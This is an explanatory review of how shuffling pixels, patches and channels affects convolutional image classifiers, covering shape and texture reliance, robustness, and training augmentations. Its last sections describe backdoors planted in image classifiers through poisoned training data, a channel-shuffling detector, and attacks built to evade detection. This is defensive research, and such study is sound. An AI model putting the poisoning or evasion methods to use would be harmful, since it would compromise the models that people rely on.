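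Shuffling every image's pixels with the same permutation keeps all the information. A fully connected layer can adapt by learning the same weights in a different order, just as reordering the next layer's weights cancels a channel-order shuffle. A convolutional layer can't adapt this way because the shuffle destroys locality, so its small filters now cover pixels from unrelated parts of the picture. If each image is shuffled differently, only the histogram of its pixel values survives.

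Shuffling the pixels of every image with the same permutation destroys no information, but it can still make a network perform worse. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes a network trained to remove noise from 100,000 photographs of faces, all scrambled by the same permutation. The best possible method would do as well as on ordinary faces, because it could unscramble the pixels, remove the noise and scramble them again. The trained network did much worse than one trained on ordinary faces.

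*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) uses pixel permutations to test measures meant to track how well a network does on new data. It applies some transformations that preserve the structure of the data and others that destroy the signal. Several measures computed from the trained weights did not respond as they should have.

### Convolutional networks trained on permuted pixels

In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained a VGG-16-style convolutional network on images all shuffled with the same permutation. For comparison, he trained a fully connected network made up of the convolutional network's last layers.

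| Images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, permuted | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The permutation hardly affected the fully connected network, as expected. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional layers raised accuracy by almost 30 points on ordinary images but lowered it by 2 points on permuted ones. The permutation hurt the convolutional layers much less on MNIST, probably because its digits, unlike the objects in CIFAR-10, are centred, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image.

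Ivan then replaced the stack of convolutions with two layers of dilated 4×4 filters, which skip pixels so that each filter spans 13×13 pixels. Accuracy on permuted CIFAR-10 images rose to 62%, which Ivan attributes to correlations between distant pixels that small filters miss. But the new network also had far fewer convolutional layers, so it may have done better partly because it distorted the pixels less before they reached the fully connected layers.

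Ivan controlled the amount of scrambling by limiting how far pixels could move. A program scanned each image row by row and swapped every pixel with a random one within a distance $D$. (A few pixels moved farther, because the program could swap the same pixel more than once.) Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell quickly as $D$ grew, until it reached the level of the full permutation. Cutting the images into patches and permuting those also lowered accuracy considerably, even with only 16 patches of 8×8 pixels.

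Ivan repeated the distance test with a single colour channel. On intact images, training on red, green or blue alone lowered accuracy by only about 2%. On scrambled images the gap was much larger, and red did worst at every distance. The full-colour version moved all three channels together, so each pixel kept its colour. A network can do almost as well without colour when shapes are intact, but colour matters much more once scrambling has damaged them. Shape and colour can therefore compensate for each other, as two hidden channels can.

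### Patches and local features

Ivan's networks trained on permuted images and could partly adapt to them. In the usual *patch shuffle* test, the network instead trains on ordinary images, and the experimenter then cuts each test image into a grid and permutes the patches. It hardly matters whether the test images share a permutation, because the network doesn't train on them. Shuffling changes the arrangement of the patches while leaving the content of each one intact. If accuracy stays high, features smaller than a patch must have been enough for most of the images.

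Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how well a network can classify images using only local features. They built BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each value in the last convolutional layer depends on a small window of the image. A linear classifier scores every window for every class, and the network averages the scores, so the positions of the windows don't affect the result.

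With windows of 33×33 pixels, the network's top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17×17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Some of the local evidence was unexpected. For example, the network often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often pose holding their catch.

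BagNets show that a network can classify ImageNet images with little knowledge of their global arrangement, but an ordinary network might use the arrangement anyway. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled by a texture-synthesis program, which roughly preserves local features. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the images very hard to recognise. The program works by matching the statistics of a network's hidden activations and doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, so the result may not extend beyond VGG.

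Their other test works for any network. They blanked out every second patch in every second row, first one patch at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, blanking the patches together changes a class score by the sum of their individual effects, provided the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches. VGG-16's tolerance of scrambled images is therefore a poor guide to how newer networks respond to them.

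### People and networks on the same shuffled images

Around the same time, an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues popularised the idea that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat and a chair, and recorded which object networks and people named. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a network may prefer one cue when shape and texture conflict without depending on it in ordinary images. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

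They selected 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories and showed them to 12 networks and 20 people. Each person saw an image in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and then picked a category or "not clear". They shuffled patches on a 3×3 grid to disturb global shape, and on a 6×6 grid to disturb local shape as well. For a 224-pixel image, these patches are about 75 and 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is designed to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

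| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Both ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, matched people on the fine grid, but it isn't a convolutional network and its training data also differs from that of the other models.

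The gap between people and networks depends partly on the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's best guess instead, the figure for ConvNeXtV2 on the fine grid rose from 65% to 75%, almost the human level. The figure for the standard ResNet-50 rose only from 28% to 36%.

The researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so a typical photograph might tolerate less shuffling.

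### Comparing the loss of shape with the loss of texture

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, because the fine shuffle did more damage than the texture filter. For that comparison to be fair, both treatments would have to remove similar amounts of information. The researchers measured the amounts on 800 ImageNet photographs, scoring an unchanged image as 1:

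| Treatment | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |

By these measures, the shuffle removed four-fifths of the shape, while the bilateral filter removed only half of the texture. Some of the difference between 28% and 80% could therefore come from the shuffle being the stronger treatment. The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy with the coarse grid than with the filter.

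The shape score compares edges at the same position before and after shuffling, so moving an intact patch lowers the score even though the shapes inside it haven't changed. The texture score averages local contrast and the share of fine detail, both capped at 1, so it can't register sharp edges that shuffling adds between patches.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments reduce a feature but never isolate it perfectly. Their case against a fixed texture bias is still fairly strong, since ConvNeXtV2 kept 93% of its accuracy after the filter removed half of the texture. The ranking of local shape above texture is less certain.

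### False edges between patches

Patch shuffling creates edges that don't belong to any object in the picture. A patch of sky may end up next to a patch of fur, with a sharp line between them. Any filter that covers the border responds to this line, and the effect spreads as later layers combine larger areas.

In a 224-pixel image, about 44% of BagNet's 33×33 windows lie entirely within one patch of a 3×3 grid, but only about 3% do on a 6×6 grid. A network that ignored global arrangement could still fail on the 6×6 grid, because almost every window would include a false edge where shuffled patches meet.

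Burgert and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the patches of an image, cutting out two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders, and pasting the strips onto the original image. The result has the false grid, but its patches are in their original positions. On an 8×8 grid, the strips cover 12% of the image.

| Network | Grid | Borders only | Full patch shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4×4 | 81% | 55% |
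| ResNet-50, standard | 8×8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 4×4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 8×8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91% | 35% |

They conclude that borders alone do not explain the damage, which is true in every row. But for the modern ResNet-50 on the 4×4 grid, the borders alone cost 13 points and the full shuffle only 16. On the 8×8 grid, this network and ConvNeXtV2 got almost the same score under the full shuffle, although the borders alone cost the ResNet 45 points and ConvNeXtV2 only 9. A similar drop under patch shuffling doesn't mean that two networks depend equally on shape. (The strips also interrupt some real edges, so the borders-only figures slightly overstate the effect of the false ones.)

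The modern training recipe included pasting pieces of one image into another. Burgert and colleagues recognise this as a possible confound, since the network may have got used to borders between pieces. But this can't fully explain its higher tolerance of shuffling, because on the 8×8 grid the borders alone hurt both ResNets about equally, while the modern one did far better under the full shuffle.

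*Patch rotation* turns each patch in place, which keeps the false edges but controls for displacement. If rotation does as much harm as shuffling, the harm probably comes from broken contours and false borders rather than from misplaced parts. The comparison is imperfect because a rotated eye or wheel may itself be harder to recognise.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) uses shuffling and rotation to test whether networks depend on large shapes, so a big loss of accuracy counts in a network's favour. One of its comparison networks was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs with altered textures that is meant to teach networks to prefer shape. This network did about as well as an ordinary one under both treatments, so preferring shape over texture is evidently different from needing unbroken outlines.

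False edges between shuffled patches matter less if the experimenter measures how well a model uses the arrangement of patches, rather than how badly it does when the arrangement is destroyed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images that contain the same patches in different arrangements and depict different objects. A model that ignores arrangement must give both images the same label, so it can get at most one of them right.

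### Colour, medical scans and satellite images

Greyscale conversion did the least harm of any treatment in the experiment with everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues also removed colour information by shuffling the red, green and blue channels of the input. Unlike greyscale conversion, this channel-order shuffle gives the network wrong colours rather than none, and may turn a red apple green.

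They trained ResNet-50s on 15 datasets to see whether the balance between shape, texture and colour depends on the subject. Because the datasets differ in their number of classes, they rescaled accuracy to

$$\frac{A_{\text{treated}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

With two equally common classes, for example, a fall from 90% to 70% gives 0.5, because half of the advantage over guessing has gone.

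The performance of networks for everyday photographs fell most after patch shuffling. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 0.24 after a 6×6 shuffle and 0.62 after texture filtering, and 88% of the classes showed the same order. The classes that tolerated shuffling best included corn, zebras, stone walls and guacamole, which look much the same in every part of the picture.

Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surfaces but no standard outline. These networks also lost a good deal of accuracy without colour. Results in medical imaging varied between datasets, but most networks relied heavily on colour. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are greyscale.

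The alternative treatments mostly gave similar results. Networks for blood cells and skin lesions performed better with rotated patches than with shuffled ones, perhaps because cells and moles have no right way up. The skin-lesion network performed worse with shuffled colours than in greyscale, so incorrect colours seem to harm performance on that task more than missing colour does.

How much a network relies on colour or texture depends on its training as well as on the subject matter of its images. Starting satellite-image networks from ImageNet weights made them slightly more sensitive to patch shuffling and reduced the damage from removing texture or colour by up to 20%.

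### Swapping sensor channels between recordings

The across-sample shuffle also works on inputs, where it is the original form of permutation importance. Zhao (2026), in *Activity Recognition from Smart Insole Sensor Data Using a Circular Dilated CNN*, applied it to a network that uses shoe sensors to distinguish standing, walking, sitting and tandem. Each recording has 160 time steps and 24 channels: 18 for pressure, three for acceleration and three for rotation. The network classified 86.42% of the test recordings correctly. Zhao then shuffled one channel at a time across the test recordings and measured the drop in accuracy.

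Several pressure channels had the largest effects. But XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 87.83% on the same data and gave more weight to some of the acceleration and rotation channels. Two models of similar accuracy can evidently rely on different sensors, as expected when sensors carry overlapping information. Zhao suggests using the scores to decide where to put sensors in future insoles. Leaving sensors out and retraining would be a safer way to decide, since a neighbouring pressure sensor might replace one that scored highly.

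Swaps within the same class also matter more here than with ten digits. They make up about 26% of all swaps in Zhao's test set, so a measured drop of 10 points could mean a drop of 13.5 points among recordings swapped with a different class.

### Swapping patches between images

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used across-sample shuffling to find out which parts of an image a classifier relies on. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, replaced one patch at a time with the patch at the same position in another image, and recorded the effect on the model's output. The effects form a map of the image in which high values mark the patches the model supposedly needs.

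To evaluate the maps, they used images in which people had outlined the animal or the diseased area. If an outline encloses $K$ pixels, the score is the fraction of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. A random map's average score would equal the fraction of the image inside the outline.

| Images | Outlined share of the image | Scores of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 25.8% to 37.7% |
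| Pets | 29.7% | 29.3% to 37.2% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9% to 2.2% |

The maps for COVID-19 were clearly better than chance, but those for collapsed lungs were not. On the pet images, most models' maps scored only a little above chance, although all but one model classified the images almost perfectly. Larger models did not reliably produce better maps. For example, ResNet-18 scored 34.5% on the COVID-19 images and ResNet-101 scored 30.1%.

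Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on cues outside the outlined areas, at least for collapsed lungs. They also point out that these areas are small. The average outlined area is 709 pixels, which is smaller than three patches, so even a good map could miss it.

Redundancy between patches is another possible explanation, particularly for pets. One patch covers half a percent of the image, and when a piece of fur disappears, the surrounding patches still show the same cat. Every patch of the cat can then score close to zero even though the model relies on the cat alone. Swapping larger blocks would help distinguish this from a real dependence on the background. But it would also make more of the image inconsistent with its surroundings, which raises the same doubts about extrapolation as shuffling a hidden channel.

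### Why input shuffles cannot detect redundant channels

Shuffling the input can't show whether a network's learned channels duplicate one another. Patches of fur can be redundant because each is predictable from the others, but this redundancy is in the image. Accuracy after a shuffle depends only on the function the network computes from image to answer. Casper and colleagues' constructions double a layer's width by adding copies of its channels or channels that the network ignores, which leaves that function unchanged. The narrow network and its widened versions would therefore give the same answer to every shuffled image.

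Input tests can still help an experimenter choose which channels to examine. If a network keeps 92% of its accuracy on greyscale images, channels that respond mainly to colour are natural candidates for removal. But the experimenter would have to find those channels, remove them and measure accuracy on both intact and damaged images, since Ivan's single-colour networks suggest that the same channels might matter much more once the shapes in an image are damaged.

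## What tolerance to shuffling says about robustness and backdoors

If some channels matter only when an image is damaged, removing them because intact images don't need them may make the network less robust. But "robustness" refers to at least four properties, and shuffling a hidden channel tests only one of them.

### Four properties called robustness

- *Tolerance of disturbed activations*: the output stays nearly the same when something goes wrong inside the network. Sathish and Sheet tested this property when they called LeNet-5x10 the more robust network.
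- *Corruption robustness*: the network still recognises images with noise, blur or similar damage.
- *Adversarial robustness*: the network withstands small changes to an image that someone has chosen to cause an error.
- *Robustness to changed data*: the network works on undamaged images from a new source, such as another camera.

Corruptions, attacks and new data all reach the network through the image, so, like the input shuffles, they can't show whether its channels are duplicated. Tolerance of disturbed activations, however, can depend heavily on duplication. In the earlier linear examples, shuffling one channel caused a squared change of 0.02 when ten channels with equal weights all carried the same quantity $x$, of variance 1, but 180.5 when two copies of $x$ had large opposed weights. Without shuffling, both layers output exactly $x$, so networks that differ only in this layer give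 the same answer to every image, whether it is clean, blurred or altered by an attacker. A shuffle of hidden channels therefore can't by itself measure how well a network handles corruptions, attacks or new data. It could still be a useful clue if training tended to produce all three abilities together with tolerance of disturbed activations, which only experiments can settle.

Copies of a channel don't help against a bad input because it affects them all in the same way. If an attacker changes the image so that $x$ rises by 1, all ten copies rise by 1, and so does the output. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' result that wide networks tolerate faults assumes that each component fails independently. Overlapping channels can reduce the effect of image noise if they respond to it differently. If ten channels each equal $x$ plus an independent error, averaging them cuts the error's variance to a tenth.

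A random disturbance is also much milder than one an adversary chooses. Let an image have $d$ values, and let $g$ be the gradient of a class score, which lists how fast the score changes with each value. A small change of length $\varepsilon$ then alters the score by about

$$\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt d}\ \text{in a random direction},\qquad \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert\ \text{in the worst direction}.$$

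A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the worst direction is about 55 times as harmful as a typical random one. A shuffling test averages over random permutations, so it can easily miss that direction.

### Networks with permanently missing activations

In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) trained networks that resisted attacks better but recognised shuffled images less well. They switched off randomly chosen positions in each channel before training and kept them off through testing. A filter with these gaps responds fully only to features whose layout fits the remaining positions.

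Luo and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker designs the changes using a different network. The ordinary network classified 95.33% of the intact images correctly but only 7.56% under a strong attack. With Random Mask, the figures were 90.08% and 90.30%. The slightly higher score on attacked images suggests that changes designed for another network barely affected this one, or that the two figures cover different images. They report that Random Mask also helped when the attacker knew the network and improved accuracy on images with random noise.

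They then shuffled patches of ImageNet photographs that both kinds of network had classified correctly with high confidence. The masked networks were consistently less accurate on the shuffled versions. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that masking makes a network rely on the spatial structure of features, which also helps it ignore an isolated patch that an attacker has altered. But robust vision doesn't have to depend on the arrangement of patches, since people tolerated patch shuffling better than most networks in Burgert and colleagues' experiment.

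The location of the missing activations made a large difference:

| Share switched off | Intact images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.33% | 2.96% |
| 70% in the early blocks | 91.83% | 47.76% |
| 70% in the late blocks | 94.61% | 3.24% |

This comparison uses a different attack from the one above. The network in the last row learned to work without most of its late activations while losing less than a point of accuracy, but it was about as easy to fool as the ordinary network.

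### Pruned networks on corrupted images

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, tested whether a network needs more channels for corrupted images than for intact ones. He froze a ConvNeXt-Base network, averaged each channel of the last layer to a single value, and trained a new linear classifier on a selection of these channels. The corrupted images came from CIFAR-100-C, a version of the CIFAR-100 test set with added noise, blur and other damage.

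| Channels removed | Intact images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.23% | 62.77% |
| 90% | 87.50% | 61.23% |
| 98% | 82.20% | 51.96% |

Removing 90% of the channels reduced accuracy on intact images by less than a point, so the last layer is highly redundant for this task. Yet corrupting the images reduced the full network's accuracy by 25 points. Pruning reduced accuracy about twice as much on corrupted images as on intact ones, so some of the surplus channels do seem to help with corrupted images.

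Shu's selection method repeatedly adds the channel with the most variance that the chosen channels can't predict linearly. This unpredicted variance, $(1-R^2)\operatorname{Var}x$, equals the loss from deleting a channel with weight 1 and refitting. With 98% of the channels removed, the method beat random selection by 1.5 points on intact images and 1.0 on corrupted ones. The 1.0-point lead is only about one and a half times the spread between random selections. The experiment also left all earlier layers intact, so it measures redundancy in the final features, not how well a fully pruned network handles corruption.

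In another test, Shu removed channels from a network that recognises cat and dog breeds. When he removed 70% of them at random, the network gave the correct breed, Birman, an average probability of 0.83. When he removed the same number starting with those whose reconstructed images were most concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, the probability fell to 0.61. Tolerance of random channel removal can therefore overstate how well a network tolerates targeted removal.

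Earlier studies of pruning, which mostly removed individual weights, reached mixed conclusions about robustness. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while becoming much worse on certain classes and more sensitive to corruption. In *A Winning Hand* (2021), Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some pruning methods produced networks at least as robust to corruption as the originals. The effect of pruning on robustness therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the number of weights removed.

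### Shuffling as a training method

Engineers also shuffle during training to make networks more accurate on new images. Kang and colleagues' PatchShuffle permutes values inside small blocks. *ShuffleBlock* (Kumawat, Kanojia and Raman, 2021) takes a small patch from the same location in many channels and shuffles the patches among those channels. *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) swaps each channel's mean and standard deviation between images.

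If a map has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and another image's version of the channel has $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, Permuted AdaIN computes

$$\tilde A=\sigma'\,\frac{A-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'.$$

For example, the map 1 3 / 1 3 has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Changing the mean to 10 and the standard deviation to 2 turns it into 8 12 / 8 12, which has the same layout. A pixel shuffle instead preserves the mean and standard deviation but destroys the layout.

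All three methods leave the network undisturbed at test time:

| Method | Typical dose in training | Network and images | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchShuffle | 2×2 blocks in 5% of images | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.67% | 94.34% |
| ShuffleBlock | 3×3 patches in up to 60% of channels | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.78% | 76.14% |
| Permuted AdaIN | 1% chance at each layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.13% | 77.82% |

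The doses of shuffling are smaller than they may appear. A 3×3 patch covers less than 1% of a 32×32 map, and Kumawat and colleagues reduced the share of channels affected in steps, reaching zero before training ended. Permuted AdaIN's 1% chance of an exchange, however, applies separately to each layer, so in a network with 50 convolutional layers, about 40% of training passes include at least one exchange.

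Kang and colleagues tried PatchShuffle with 30 combinations of block size and frequency. It beat ordinary training in 23 of them, but did worse in most of those that shuffled 30% of images. When Kumawat and colleagues shuffled whole channels instead of patches, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.57% to 25.48%.

The direction of the gains is more certain than their size. Kumawat and colleagues report accuracies of 74.61% and 74.11% on CIFAR-100 for what appear to be identical settings, so differences of half a point may be chance. On ImageNet, ShuffleBlock raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.30% to 77.42%. But Nuriel and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 that reached 77.1%, and Permuted AdaIN raised it only to 77.7%. Part of ShuffleBlock's gain may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

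### Redundancy or tolerance of one shuffle

Training with a shuffle could make a network redundant, or it could teach the network to ignore whatever that shuffle destroys. Suppose the shuffle replaces single channels' values with another image's, and each channel has the same small probability $q$ of being shuffled. This adds $2q$ to the expected loss for a single channel of weight 1, but only $0.2q$ in total for ten copies of weight 0.1, so this kind of training would favor redundancy.

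A network can adapt to PatchShuffle more easily, without duplicating channels, because a filter that gives equal weight to all positions in a block is unaffected by the order of the pixels. It can cope with Permuted AdaIN by relying less on each channel's mean and spread. ShuffleBlock is the most likely of the three to produce similar channels, because exchanging patches between identical channels changes nothing. But if all channels became identical, they would carry only one channel's worth of information, which may be why shuffling whole channels did so much damage.

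Neither Kang and colleagues nor Kumawat and colleagues measured overlap between channels, so their accuracy gains don't show which solution the networks learned. One could train the same network with and without each shuffle, then compare how well the channels in a layer predict one another. Zeroing channels in both networks would show whether the tolerance extends to a disturbance absent from training.

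Kang and colleagues did test whether tolerance carries over to damaged images. They changed randomly chosen pixels of the MNIST test digits to black or white and measured the error rate:

| Training | Error with 10% of pixels changed | Error with 50% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean digits | 11.78% | 78.41% |
| PatchShuffle, clean digits | 2.67% | 54.67% |
| Ordinary, equally noisy digits | 1.44% | 10.02% |

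PatchShuffle clearly helped against a kind of damage the network had not seen. Both the shuffle and the noise disturb fine detail, which probably explains the transfer. But training on the noise itself worked far better, especially when half the pixels were changed. Nuriel and colleagues also report gains on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Finding backdoors by shuffling channels

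Shuffling can also help find *backdoors*, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants through the training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square, to some training images so the network learns to associate the trigger with a chosen target class. The network then classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (2022) that networks encode triggers in a few channels and ordinary image content in many. They counted a channel as active if its average response was at least 20% of the strongest channel's. In the second-to-last layer of one infected network, a triggered image activated a single channel, while a clean image activated many.

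That count exaggerates the contrast somewhat because the threshold is relative. Suppose a clean image produces responses between 1 and 2 in every channel. If the trigger raises one channel to 20, the threshold rises to 4 and all the others count as inactive, even if their responses haven't changed.

To search for an infected class, Cai and colleagues use the suspect network and its possibly poisoned training data:

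1. Divide the images by label.
2. Randomly reorder the input channels of the last convolutional layer's weights, then those of the last two layers, and so on, staying within the last four.
3. For each image $x$, compare the last convolutional layer's output in the original network, $f(x)$, with its output in the network with $n$ shuffled layers, $f_n(x)$.
4. For each class $k$, calculate how much the size of this change varies between its images, $D_k$:

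$$s_n(x)=\lVert f(x)-f_n(x)\rVert_2,\qquad y_k(n)=\operatorname*{std}_{x\in D_k}s_n(x).$$

5. Plot $y_k(n)$ against $n$ and measure how far each class's curve lies from the median curve. A small extra term accounts for differences in shape.
6. Flag the network if one class is an extreme outlier. That class is the suspected target.

Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to clean images having backup channels when a shuffle creates a mismatch. But the test detects concentrated activation and doesn't require clean features to have redundant copies. Swapping channels with equal activations is harmless even if they represent different features, whereas reordering the values 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 usually sends the 10 to a different weight.

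The standard deviation is probably useful partly because the target class mixes triggered and ordinary images, which respond differently to the shuffle. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with visible triggers, the attack altered 10% of the training images and gave them the target label, so the target class contained about 5,000 triggered images and nearly as many ordinary ones. If the average responses of the two groups differ by $\Delta$ and a share $q$ of the class carries the trigger, the mixture adds $q(1-q)\Delta^2$ to the variance. This is about $0.25\Delta^2$ in the experiments, but it would be only $0.08\Delta^2$ if the attacker had altered 1% of the training images. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, however, because the method also worked when every image in the target class carried the trigger.

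### Detection results and later tests

Cai and colleagues tested seven combinations of network, dataset and attack, using 25 infected and 25 clean networks for each. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen infected network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored between 0.880 and 1.000, while two earlier detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, scored between 0.314 and 0.706. Their method also needed far less computation than Neural Cleanse.

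With a fixed threshold, the method classified 330 of the 350 networks correctly. This figure is optimistic because Cai and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same networks, which someone with a single suspect network could not do.

The method assumes that infected classes are a minority, because it compares every class with the median. With two target classes among the ten in CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.978, but with five it fell to 0.770. Shuffling more layers also weakened detection. The method needs no trusted clean images, but it needs the suspect training data, which someone who downloads a trained network may not have.

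Cai and colleagues also retrained infected networks while shuffling their channels, to make the trigger easier to reconstruct. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.4% to 16.2%, but the trigger still worked every time. Retraining let the weights adapt, whereas the detection test keeps them fixed, so this result does not necessarily contradict the claim that clean features have backups and triggers don't. As in Islam and colleagues' experiment, a changing channel order leaves the next layer with little more than the sum of its inputs. One strong response raises that sum whichever channel carries it, which is enough to signal a trigger but not to distinguish ten kinds of object.

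The shuffling detector did much worse in a later test on a different attack. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) applied it to newly constructed infected networks and reported an average AUROC of 0.469, no better than guessing. The researchers who built these networks were trying to evade detection, so the result doesn't measure how well the detector works on ordinary backdoors, but it does show that a network with a normal shuffling score can still be infected.

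Other detectors have also performed poorly in broader tests. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing methods on 1,200 infected and 210 clean networks. Six of them found between 22% and 64% of the infected networks. The seventh found 88% but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. The comparison did not include channel shuffling, so it is unclear how well Cai and colleagues' results would hold up across so many attacks and architectures.

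Yu and colleagues instead look for unusual weights and biases in the final layer, which takes about a millisecond and requires no images. They report finding 97.17% of the infected networks and wrongly flagging 0.95% of the clean ones, after tuning the method on 864 other infected networks and 160 clean ones. They also found that the final features of triggered images formed a separate cluster in some networks but were mixed with those of clean images in others. A shuffling test would probably struggle with the mixed cases, because it relies on shuffling affecting the network's predictions differently for triggered and clean images.
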